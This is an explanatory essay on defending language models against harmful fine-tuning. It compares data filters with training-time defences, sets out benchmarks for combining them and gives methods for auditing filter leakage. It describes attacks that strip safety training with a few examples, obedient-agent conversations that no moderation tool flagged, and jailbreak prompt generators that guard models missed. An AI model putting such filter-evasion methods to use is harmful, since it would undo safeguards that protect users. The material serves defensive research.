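# Combining data filters with training-time defences against harmful fine-tuning, and testing a defence on the harm that survives filtering

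## Harmful fine-tuning and the two places a filter can stand

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, much of it from the web, that runs to hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of examples, which adapts the model to a task or a manner of answering. Developers also use it for safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines to help with malware or weapons. All of these stages adjust the same numbers, the model's weights, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one did.

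Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a model produce harmful output or gives it harmful knowledge. If a model learned about dangerous pathogens in pretraining and was then trained to refuse questions about them, fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal, but if it never learned about them, fine-tuning has to teach it the subject.

Research on harmful fine-tuning grew rapidly from the autumn of 2023. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), lists three papers from 4 and 5 October 2023, all reporting that a little fine-tuning could break a model's safety training. In one of them, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on ten harmful questions with harmful answers, making five passes over the set. They had access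 to GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, where the job cost less than $0.20. The other model was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. None of the test requests had appeared in the training examples, so the models had generalised from ten harmful answers to many other prohibited requests.

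Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when nobody intends it to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary public set of instructions and helpful answers, the share of replies given the worst harmfulness grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Both models are long out of date, and their percentages are only of historical interest.

A developer can use a filter to try to keep harmful data away from the model. It can also use a training-time defence, which changes how the model trains so that such data does less damage. OpenAI's and Meta's models lost their safety training to the same ten examples. OpenAI could have inspected the examples because it received them, whereas Meta had already released its model's weights.

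### When the weights are public

In the released-weights pipeline, the developer can filter data only before pretraining. It uses a corpus filter to remove documents on subjects the model should not know, then pretrains on the rest. It can then add a post-training safeguard such as circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text, before publishing the weights. An attacker can download the weights and fine-tune them on a private machine, using harmful data from any source and choosing the learning rate and number of steps. The developer cannot filter that data or recall the downloaded copies.

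In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built this pipeline with models of 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out biology text as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Their simulated attacker fine-tuned on a collection of research papers from which they had also drawn the filter's keywords, so the attack put back the kind of material that the filter had removed. The number of harmful documents the corpus filter missed therefore matters only through their effect on the weights before the attack began.

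The harm that survives filtering here is leftover knowledge. Some of it comes from documents that the filter missed. Some may come from permitted text, since Qi and colleagues had already warned that a model pretrained on carefully selected data might still generalise to harmful behaviour. Researchers can't list this knowledge item by item, so they have to infer it from the model's answers, which is unreliable. The most strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 35.4% on a four-option test of the unwanted biology, against 43.0% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing, but it fell to chance when it had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing the options. Part of its score above chance may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

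### When customers upload the data

In the fine-tuning-service pipeline, a customer uploads a dataset and the provider runs an upload filter over it. The provider then fine-tunes a copy of its model on the examples that pass, using any training-time defence it chooses, and serves the finished model through its own interface. The customer never has access to the weights and has little control over the training. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's service let Qi and colleagues set only the number of passes over the data.

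Huang and colleagues state the usual threat model. A share *p* of the uploaded examples is harmful, and the other 1 − *p* is ordinary task data. The uploader may be an attacker, perhaps one who wants to make the provider liable for the model's output, or a careless customer who never checked the data. The provider wants a model that stays safe and does the customer's task about as well as it would without a defence. The provider usually has its own set of harmful questions with safe answers, and often some with harmful answers as well. These must not be the attacker's own examples, because that would make the test of the defence meaningless.

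Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) give numbers for this scheme in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. The customer normally submits 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The provider has 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, and does not know in advance whether an upload contains anything harmful.

In this pipeline, some harmful training examples survive the filter, and an experimenter can count them. Huang and colleagues measured a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Applied to an upload of 1,000 examples with 100 harmful, it would pass about eight harmful examples along with some 867 harmless ones. Eight is uncomfortably close to the ten that sufficed in 2023, but those ten made up the whole training set. The eight would be under 1% of the filtered data, so a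 provider cannot tell from the count alone how much harm to expect.

The examples that survive the filter need not resemble the harmful ones it caught. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the role of an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocent requests. No moderation tool they tried flagged any of them. After ten passes over these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies with the highest harmfulness score to 87.3% of the harmful test requests. The Alpaca result is an even harder problem for a provider that relies on filtering alone, because that upload contained nothing harmful to catch.

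### Measuring the filter and the model

Recall is the share of all harmful items that a filter catches. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98.21% for test documents on the unwanted subject.

The leakage rate is the share of harmful data that gets through the filter, or one minus recall. For that keyword list it was 1.79%. Recall and leakage both depend on the data as well as the filter. Of 100 harmful instructions from the 2023 attack, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17, a leakage rate of 83%, while GPT-4, judging whole exchanges, flagged all 100.

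Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The keyword list had a precision of 44.02% in the test, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred to remove too much. A provider with paying customers may be less willing to discard harmless data, and precision can change sharply from one customer to the next. The upload filter of Ham and colleagues caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts whether the customer's ordinary data was school mathematics or general instructions, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the mathematics prompts and 23% of the general ones. If a tenth of the upload is harmful, those rates imply a precision of about 83% with the mathematics data and 33% with the general data.

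After training, the model answers a fixed set of harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the percentage of its responses that a judge model labels harmful. In the experiments of Ham and colleagues, a score of 16.2 means that the judge labelled about 162 of 1,000 responses harmful. Papers define the score slightly differently. The 2023 figures above count only responses given the worst of five grades, so they are not on the same scale.

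Tamper resistance is how much modification of its weights or activations a model withstands before the unwanted behaviour returns. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps or tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Such figures cover only the attacks tested, and O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably draw out more of the unwanted behaviour from their models.

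### Why results do not transfer

Even if a corpus filter and an upload filter both let through 2% of harmful items, there are several reasons not to treat them as equally good.

Whether a pretraining filter protects against harmful fine-tuning may depend on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, from propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They hypothesise that pretraining filters can durably remove knowledge but not propensities. For the claim about propensities, they cite models that another group pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. If the hypothesis holds, a filter that keeps virology out of a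 model may do nothing against ten fine-tuning examples that teach compliance, which is mostly what experiments on fine-tuning services measure.

Who controls the training run matters as much. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-grade replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%. A provider can make that mixture compulsory, but an attacker with downloaded weights will leave the safe examples out, so this kind of defence has no value in the released-weights pipeline, however well it scores in the provider's. Conversely, resistance at step 10,000 matters a lot when the attacker decides when to stop, but much less to a provider whose jobs consist of a few passes over a thousand examples.

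I also know of no sound way to convert a fall in accuracy on biology questions, which *Deep Ignorance* measured, into a fall in harmful score. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no separate stage of instruction fine-tuning or safety training, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose. A harmful score counts objectionable replies, and a model can get a high one even if those replies are technically worthless.

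A company could run both pipelines by pretraining a model on a filtered corpus and then selling fine-tuning on it. The two filters would have different leakage, and the company would need to test the combination rather than add up results from each pipeline.

### One layer in place

Most developers who face harmful fine-tuning already use some defence against it, so the practical question is whether a second is worth adding.

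Results from Ham and colleagues show that, for a provider with an upload filter, two defences can reduce harm almost equally but differ widely in their effect on the customer's task. With a tenth of the upload harmful and no filter, ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-trained model gave a harmful score of 16.2. Filtering alone lowered the score to 1.9, with 42.5% accuracy on the customer's task, school mathematics. Adding Booster, a defence applied during safety training, lowered the score to 1.3, with 43.6% accuracy. Adding Vaccine instead, a defence applied at the same stage, lowered the score to 1.2 but cut accuracy to 22.1%, about half the accuracy with Booster.

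Booster without a filter scored 5.9 at the same harmful share and 75.0 when half the upload was harmful. Adding the filter lowered these scores to 1.3 and 1.5. The filter accounted for most of the protection in this experiment, but its developers had tuned it on BeaverTails, the same public dataset that supplied the harmful examples, which made those examples easier to catch. A filter applied to unfamiliar data would leave more harmful examples for the defence to handle.

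For a developer that releases weights, filtering adds little computation if pretraining has not yet begun. The most compute-intensive filtering set-up in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the computation of a training run. A developer with a finished model and a post-training safeguard would have to pretrain again to benefit from filtering, while one with a filtered model can add a safeguard afterwards with much less computation. Either developer needs to know how much of the remaining harm the second defence would remove, and whether that justifies the expense and the loss of usefulness.

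## What it means for a filter and a defence to compose

A filter and a training-time defence compose when using both leaves less harm than using the better one alone, with an acceptable loss of usefulness in the model. Engineers in safety-critical fields routinely add redundant safeguards, a practice O'Brien and colleagues call by its usual names, defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model. In the Swiss cheese model, every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Only an experiment can establish how far the holes in a given filter and defence line up.

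### The four-arm comparison

The experiment needs four versions of the same pipeline. Each resulting model answers the same harmful prompts, and the same judge grades the answers, which gives four harm scores:

- H0, with neither layer
- HF, with the filter only
- HD, with the training-time defence only
- HFD, with both

In a fine-tuning service, all four versions start from the same model and the same customer upload. For released weights, the experimenter pretrains one model on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, adds the post-training safeguard to a copy of each, and then runs the same attack on all four. The attack needs a fixed amount of data and a fixed number of training steps, because a longer attack usually raises every score.

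Dropping the HD or H0 arm would save money but make the results harder to interpret. Without HD, an experimenter who sees harm fall when the defence is added to the filter cannot tell whether the defence would have done as well alone, making the filter unnecessary. Without H0, the experimenter cannot calculate what proportion of the harm either layer removed. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they test pairs of drugs. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015), a review of their methods, lists the same conditions (no drug, each drug alone, both together) as the three or four measurements that the simplest analyses need.

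The experimenter should also measure usefulness in every arm, since a model that refuses everything has a harm score of zero. In Ham and colleagues' experiments, Vaccine achieved a low harm score but greatly reduced accuracy on the customer's task.

### Three criteria

The weakest criterion is that HFD is lower than both HF and HD. Foucquier and Guedj call the equivalent test for drugs Highest Single Agent. A pair that passes does better than either layer alone, which may be all a developer needs to know if the second layer takes few resources to add. Passing is very limited evidence that the layers reinforce each other.

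A more demanding criterion compares HFD with a product benchmark:

HFD ≤ HF × HD / H0

The filter alone leaves a fraction HF/H0 of the original harm, and the defence alone leaves HD/H0. If the defence removes the same proportion of the harm whether or not a filter has run, the two together leave the product of those fractions, which gives a harm score of HF × HD / H0. Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. In an example from *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations*, two drugs each limit a tumour's growth to 40% of its untreated level, so the rule predicts 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, for the pair.

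The strictest criterion is that the pair meets the benchmark and neither layer weakens the other's protection against any kind of harm it was meant to stop. This no-conflict criterion needs a separate score for each kind of harm, because the total score can be good even when protection against one kind has weakened.

### An invented example

Suppose that H0 = 60, HF = 20 and HD = 15. These numbers are invented. The filter leaves a third of the harm and the defence leaves a quarter, so the product benchmark is 20 × 15 / 60 = 5.

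If HFD = 5, the pair meets the benchmark exactly, because the defence cuts harm by three quarters both without the filter (60 to 15) and with it (20 to 5).

If HFD = 12, the filter and defence together leave three points less harm than the defence alone. But the defence now removes only 40% of the harm that the filter leaves, and the filter removes only 20% of the harm that the defence leaves, though it removed two thirds of the harm by itself. A developer might reasonably decide that a three-point improvement does not justify running a filter.

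If HFD = 18, adding the filter to the defence has raised the harm score by three points. An experimenter who skipped the defence-only arm would see harm fall from 20 to 18 and report a modest improvement.

The two layers can conflict even when HFD = 5. Suppose there are 1,000 test prompts, so a score of 15 means 150 harmful answers. With the defence alone, 10 of those 150 concern weapons. With both layers, there are only 50 harmful answers, but 40 concern weapons. The total meets the product benchmark, but the pair fails the no-conflict criterion because it gives four times as many harmful answers about weapons as the defence alone.

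### Points removed and proportions removed

An experimenter could instead add up the points of harm that each layer removes. Two layers that do not affect each other should then give HFD = HF + HD − H0. For the invented scores that is −25, which is impossible, because the filter's 40 points and the defence's 45 add up to more than the 60 points there are to remove.

The same four scores can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the scale. If HFD = 4, the defence removes 80% of the harm when a filter has run and 75% when none has, so the filter makes the defence more effective on the ratio scale. But the defence removes 16 points of harm with the filter and 45 without it, so the filter makes the defence much less effective on the additive scale.

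Whenever both layers reduce harm, the additive prediction is lower than the product benchmark by (H0 − HF) × (H0 − HD) / H0, which in the example is 40 × 45 / 60 = 30 points. A result between the two looks like reinforcement on the ratio scale and interference on the additive scale. Foucquier and Guedj describe a case in which two drugs each produce 25% of the maximum effect. The additive rule predicts 50% for the pair and Bliss independence predicts about 44%, so a pair that reached 47% would count as synergistic under Bliss independence and antagonistic under the additive rule.

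The ratio scale is the better default for harm scores because a layer can only remove harm that is still there, and no score can go below zero. The number of points removed still matters to whoever pays for the defence. In the example with HFD = 5, the defence removes 15 points from a filtered pipeline, a third of what it removes from an unfiltered one, and probably costs about the same to run.

Neither scale is much use if the filter leaves almost no harm. If HF were 1 rather than 20, the benchmark would be 0.25, or two or three harmful answers in 1,000, and a few mistakes by the judge model could decide the result. In Ham and colleagues' Booster experiment, adding the defence to the filter prevented only about six more harmful answers in 1,000. When so little harm remains, the filter has worked well on that dataset, but the experimenter needs harder data to learn much about the defence.

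Ratios are also only meaningful if a score of zero means no harm. On the four-option biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing. The strictest filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%, which is a drop from 18.0 to 10.4 points above guessing, so 58% of the unwanted knowledge remains by this measure. Dividing the raw accuracies would give 82% instead, and an experimenter who multiplied raw accuracies would get a meaningless benchmark.

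### Why the benchmark is only a reference point

Pharmacologists use Bliss independence as a null model, a prediction of what two drugs would do together if neither affected the other. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* explains that it was meant for drugs that act on different targets. It is a natural choice here because a filter acts on data and a training-time defence acts on the model's training. But a filter and a defence can do worse than Bliss independence predicts even if they don't interfere with each other, and a combination that does better than predicted may still not be worth using.

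One reason is that the examples that survive a filter are a selected group. Suppose, for simplicity, that every harmful answer traces back to one kind of training example, and that each layer either neutralises that kind or does not. In the invented example, the filter fails on kinds responsible for 20 points of harm and the defence on kinds responsible for 15. HFD is 0 if the filter catches everything the defence cannot handle, and 15 if it catches none of it, in which case the filter adds nothing to the defence. The benchmark of 5 assumes that the two sets of failures overlap only as much as chance would produce. A score of 12 could therefore come from two layers that work as well together as they do alone but fail on many of the same kinds. A score of 18 is above the maximum of 15 that overlap can explain, so unless it is measurement error, one layer must have weakened the other.

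If developers train a filter and a defence on the same public collection of blatantly harmful answers, both may fail on disguised ones, such as the conversations with an obedient agent that no moderation tool flagged in Qi and colleagues' study. But the harmful examples that pass the filter might be milder than those it catches, and easier for the defence to handle. Testing the defence on harmful examples drawn at random cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the sample includes examples that the filter would have removed.

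Another reason is that harm to a model is not proportional to the number of harmful examples. When Ham and colleagues used Booster without a filter, five times as many harmful examples did nearly thirteen times the harm. When harm rises this steeply, two layers together can be far more effective than the benchmark predicts. For example, a model might stay safe with up to 5 harmful examples, and a defence might raise that limit to 50. If an upload contains 100 harmful examples and the filter passes 8, the filter alone fails because 8 is more than 5, and the defence alone fails because 100 is more than 50, but the two together keep the model safe. Foucquier and Guedj use the term coalism for drugs that work only in combination.

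The relation can also fail because some damage comes from data that is not overtly harmful, as Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) cites this limit of filtering as one reason to strengthen a model during safety training, before customers supply any data.

*DataShield* (2026) measured this effect. It used 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on the full Alpaca data caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. Removing the riskiest-looking fifth of the examples made the models safer, but some remained much less safe than before fine-tuning. The share of examples that a filter removes is therefore a poor guide to HF, which has to be measured by training a model on the remaining examples.

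A pair that beats the benchmark may still be less effective than putting the same resources into one layer. Foucquier and Guedj describe two drugs with identical dose–effect curves, where a dose of 4 of either gives 25% of the effect and a dose of 8 gives 91%. Combining a dose of 4 of each to achieve 60% would count as synergistic, since Bliss independence predicts 43%, but a dose of 8 of either drug alone would achieve 91%. Similarly, a stricter filter might outperform a lenient filter plus a defence. Running each layer at several strengths would test this. For drugs, Foucquier and Guedj warn that fewer than three dose levels are unlikely to be enough to demonstrate synergy.

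### How one defence can undo another

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) traces conflicts between defences to two causes. First, an earlier defence may rely on a weakness that a later one removes. For example, a developer can watermark an image classifier by training it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small pattern appears, which later helps to prove ownership. Adversarial training, which makes a model robust to small malicious changes in its input, tends to suppress the response that serves as the watermark. Second, a later defence may override the changes an earlier one made, as when a second round of training alters the whole model.

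Duddu and colleagues turned these causes into a flowchart, Def\Con, that predicts whether two defences will conflict without training anything. If both act at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one reduces. On eight pairs that other researchers had already tested, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs) of 90%. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages, scored 40%. On 30 pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, Def\Con scored 86% and the simpler rule 36%.

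Under Def\Con, a filter should combine safely with a training-time defence applied after it, because the filter does not rely on a weakness in the model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Duddu and colleagues tested only image classifiers and excluded data sanitisation, the closest thing to a filter on their list, because they did not consider it robust. The flowchart could also miss a conflict specific to language models, in which a safeguard that trains on harmful text might in principle teach a filtered model some of what the filter had removed from its training data.

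In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700 combinations of defences on an image classifier. The defences included a filter of sorts, a tool that removes outliers from the training data. Removing outliers and then using adversarial training improved the measures for both defences by more than 5%. However, they also found conflicts in three pairs that Duddu and colleagues had judged compatible, including adversarial training with a method of fingerprinting models. Differences in the techniques and datasets may explain the disagreement. If so, a prediction for one filter and one defence may not hold for another pair.

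Under Def\Con's rules, combining two training-time defences is riskier because both alter the whole model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* merges Vaccine and Booster into a single training method instead of applying them in sequence. Experiments on Llama-2-7B still showed a trade-off, and no method was best overall.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements on language models in *Defenses at Odds*. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. They applied two defences in sequence, always for different risks, which gave 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all. They counted a conflict when the later defence reduced its own target risk but the risk addressed by the earlier one rose. They found 57 conflicts, in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a fairness defence, 18 of the 48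 that began with safety and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy. Most models kept nearly all their general knowledge, so a broad collapse in ability does not explain the conflicts.

To measure how much protection a conflict destroys, Meng and colleagues define a relative regression rate:

RRR = (S2 − S1) / (S0 − S1)

Here S is the score for the risk that the earlier defence addresses, measured before any defence (S0), after the earlier defence (S1) and after both (S2). A rate of 0 means the earlier defence's protection is intact, 1 means it is all gone, and a negative rate means the later defence has reduced that risk further.

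The order in which defences are applied can matter, as results on the smallest Llama model show. Preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones, lowered the model's rate of harmful answers from 0.6535 to 0.4670. RMU, a privacy defence that disrupts the model's internal representation of content it should forget, then raised the rate to 0.5248. RMU therefore undid 0.0578 of the 0.1865 gain in safety, a relative regression rate of 0.31. In the reverse order, the relative regression rate for the privacy protection was −0.058, which means DPO slightly improved it. Results also varied between models. NPO, another privacy defence, reversed 70% of DPO's safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but added to the gain on the larger one.

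The 57 conflicts were often less serious than the count suggests, because it includes any increase in the earlier risk, however small. The smallest increase reversed only 0.04% of the earlier gain. By the published rates, 31 of the 57 reversed more than a tenth of that gain.

Meng and colleagues also compared the changes each defence made to the model's internal activations in 11 cases. In all eight cases where protection fell, the later defence's changes opposed the earlier one's, much like the overriding that Duddu and colleagues describe. A training penalty on opposing changes removed the loss of protection in six conflicts while keeping about 97% or more of the later defence's benefit. Developers may therefore be able to fix such conflicts, at least when they control both rounds of training.

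These results suggest that a filter and a training-time defence could conflict, but they are not an estimate of how likely that is. Meng and colleagues ran each pair only once, so they do not claim that the same pairs would conflict again with a different random seed. None of the six defences was a data filter, and the paired defences addressed different risks, whereas a filter and a defence against harmful fine-tuning address the same one.

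The relative regression rate is easy to apply here too. If the defence is the protection already in place, the invented example with HFD = 18 gives a rate of (18 − 15) / (60 − 15), or 0.07, so adding the filter reversed about 7% of the defence's gain. With HFD = 12 the rate is −0.07, which counts as no conflict even though HFD is seven points above the product benchmark.

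## Measuring what the filter lets through

To test a defence on the harm that gets past a filter, a developer first needs to know how much gets past. The developer has to audit a random sample of the documents that passed, rather than those the filter removed, and scale up the result. Harmful documents may make up one in a thousand of the passed documents, or fewer.

### Auditing a sample

The developer first chooses a filter and threshold and keeps both unchanged, because changing either changes which documents survive. The developer then runs the filter over the corpus, draws documents at random from those that pass, and labels each by a method independent of the filter. The labeller could be a subject specialist, or a large model that reads each document in full against a written definition of harm. A model that supplied the filter's training labels is a bad choice because it would probably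 repeat the filter's mistakes and make leakage look lower than it is. Labellers should not see the filter's scores, and mixing in some removed documents stops them from assuming that every document is harmless.

Suppose, with invented counts, that a filter removes 80,000 of 1,000,000 documents with a precision of 44%, so it has caught 35,200 harmful ones. The developer audits 4,000 of the 920,000 that passed and finds 3 harmful documents. That is 0.075% of the sample, which implies about 690 survivors in all:

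leakage rate = 690 / (35,200 + 690) = 1.9%

An estimate based on three documents is very uncertain. The exact 95% binomial interval for 3 in 4,000 is about 0.015% to 0.22%. That corresponds to about 140 to 2,000 survivors, or leakage of roughly 0.4% to 5.4%.

Some harmful documents may pass the filter even if an audit finds none. By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* documents includes no harmful one, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of drawing *n* harmless documents in a row, (1 − *q*)^*n*, falls to 5% when the harmful share *q* is about 3/*n*. For 4,000 documents the limit is 0.075%, which corresponds to 690 survivors and 1.9% leakage. To show that leakage is below 0.1%, the developer would have to audit about 78,000 passed documents without finding a harmful one.

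The precision of 44% is also an estimate, but its uncertainty matters less. If it came from 1,000 removed documents, its margin of error of about three points would only move the leakage estimate between 1.8% and 2.1%. Labelling mistakes are more serious. A labeller who wrongly calls one harmless document in a thousand harmful would add about four false survivors to this audit, more than the three it found, so someone should check every positive again. A labeller who overlooks a third of the harmful documents makes the estimate about a third too low.

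Auditing only near misses, the documents that almost triggered the filter, is an efficient way to find harmful documents for a later test, but it can't put a limit on how many got through in total. Suppose the filter flags documents with two listed keywords, and that 60,000 of the passed documents contain one keyword and 860,000 contain none. The developer audits 2,000 from each group and finds 15 harmful documents in the first and none in the second. The first group then holds about 450 harmful documents, but the second could hold up to 1,290.

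An experimenter who planted the harmful examples in an upload can count those that pass, but a provider auditing real uploads cannot. Harmful examples probably cluster in a few customers' datasets, so a provider would learn little about the next thousand customers from 4,000 examples drawn from 20 customers. The provider should sample across many uploads and calculate the confidence interval by upload rather than by example.

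The result also depends on the definition of harm. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) filtered the training images for a text-to-image model. One safety classifier flagged 1.2% of the images, but 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four classifiers. If a flag from any of the four counts as unsafe, the first classifier alone would have missed more than 90% of the unsafe images. They also checked the images that passed the filter, using judges that had played no part in the filtering, and 1.0% of these images were rated unsafe by a majority of the judges.

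### Checking a published recall figure

The 44% in the invented example is close to the measured precision of a real keyword list, the one in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues). The paper's appendix reports 44% precision at 98% recall for that list, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes those figures to the "hazardous biology classifier". The classifier is a separate second stage, a fine-tuned ModernBERT language model that reviews documents the list has flagged. *Beyond Data Filtering* also links the figures to the removal of over 8% of the training data, but the keyword list alone removed that share.

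The precision figure does not apply to a raw web corpus. About 36% of the test documents (10,809 of 30,330) were on the unwanted subject, a far higher share than on the web, and precision falls as that share falls. The harmless test documents were also unusually difficult to classify. The published rates imply that the list wrongly flagged about 69% of them, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

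The recall figure also doesn't measure how many harmful web pages the list missed, because O'Brien and colleagues drew the test's web documents from those the list had already flagged. They then had a large Llama model label these documents, and the list was certain to catch all 1,027 that the model labelled as being on the unwanted subject. Recall without the web documents was 98.02%, and adding 1,027 certain catches gives exactly the published 98.21%. The rest of the test consists of scientific papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, and versions that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The leakage rate of 1.79% is good evidence about text of that kind, but only an audit of passed documents could measure how many harmful web pages the list let through.

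Llama's labels give a rough estimate of the list's precision on the web. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web documents as being on the unwanted subject, about 11%. If that precision applied to the invented example, the filter would have caught about 9,100 harmful documents instead of 35,200, and with the same 690 survivors, the leakage rate would be 7%.

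### What each kind of filter tends to miss

O'Brien and colleagues use a keyword list as the first stage of their filter because it takes very little computation. The list has 6,178 terms and flags any document that contains at least two. Some of the terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", are common in harmless medical writing, so false alarms are likely. A list like this also tends to miss text that covers the subject in everyday words or in another language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three difficulties of filtering: the internet has many languages, moderation can be culturally biased, and harmfulness can depend on context.

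A trained classifier can recognise a subject without particular keywords, but it is less reliable on text unlike its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, so they added the rewritten papers and web pages to reduce this weakness. An otherwise innocent document can also contain harmful material. Their classifier scored long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk exceeded a deliberately low threshold of 0.0105.

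A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a content policy. Ham and colleagues tested several filters on harmful prompts from five sources, always with the same harmless prompts for comparison. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 100 for a perfect filter:

| Source of harmful prompts | Linear classifier | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Ref-Teacher |
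|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5 | 64.1 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| JailbreakBench | 69.8 | 88.7 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| Toxic-chat | 75.7 | 57.0 | 44.4 | 87.0 |
| GCG | 52.4 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 92.9 |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 48.4 | 9.3 | 52.2 | 82.1 |

GCG and AutoDAN-turbo are automated methods of writing prompts that get past a model's safety training. Of the first three filters, Llama Guard 3 did best on GCG prompts and worst on AutoDAN-turbo prompts. The harmless prompts, and therefore its false alarms, were the same throughout, so its score must have dropped from 89.7 to 9.3 largely because it missed harmful prompts. This was the released model, not the version tuned on BeaverTails that Ham and colleagues used in their main experiments.

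Ham and colleagues trained the linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, using BeaverTails and Alpaca. It did well on new BeaverTails prompts but much worse on GCG and AutoDAN-turbo, as classifiers usually do on unfamiliar data.

Ref-Teacher, Ham and colleagues' own filter, also works on activations. It subtracts a safety-trained model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. It then flags any prompt whose activations point closely enough in that direction. Ref-Teacher generalised best of the four, but it checks only the prompt, and the harm in a fine-tuning example may be in the answer or in what the example does to the model.

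### Harm that no content label catches

The filters described so far all look for harmful content, so they can miss examples that contain none but still weaken a model's safety training, such as Qi and colleagues' obedient-agent conversations or the Alpaca dataset. The same effect occurs in image models. Friedrich and colleagues took a model trained without flagged images and fine-tuned it on a small, entirely safe set, and its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. An audit that labels content would find no harmful examples in such data, so a filter can show zero leakage even though fine-tuning on the filtered data makes the model harmful.

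Attackers can exploit this gap with datasets whose examples each look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore consider filters that check examples one at a time insufficient (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*).

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, filter on an example's expected effect on the model instead of its content. Ideally, they would fine-tune the model with and without each example and compare its safety, but that would take at least one extra training run per example. Their implicit harmfulness score approximates the comparison with gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase it fastest. For a training example *x*, the score is

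FIHS(*x*) = *g*(∇*L*(*x*)) · ∇*S*

Here *L*(*x*) is the training loss on the example, *g* is the training algorithm's adjustment to the gradient, and *S* is a measure of safety. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the weights in the direction −*g*(∇*L*). If the dot product is positive, that step also lowers *S*, and the example is likely to make the model less safe.

Hu and colleagues needed a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights, so that they could compute its gradient. They give the model a harmful question and compare its scores for two possible first words of the reply. "I" usually begins a refusal, and "Sure" usually begins an acceptance. *S* is the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure". One harmful question is enough in practice, because scores based on one question correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others. Scoring a dataset takes about as long as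 one pass of fine-tuning over it.

The threshold adapts to each upload. The provider first fine-tunes a model on the whole upload and tests its safety. If the model passes, the provider removes nothing. Otherwise, it scores the data and checks whether two overlapping bell curves fit the scores much better than one. If they do, it removes everything that scores above the top of the lower-scoring group. If not, it removes everything more than two standard deviations above the mean. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy on the remaining data, lowering the threshold if that copy is unsafe and raising it if the copy does the customer's task badly. After a set number of failures, the provider rejects the job. Because the threshold varies, an audit of this filter has to hold the whole procedure fixed, and leakage measured on one upload may not hold for the next.

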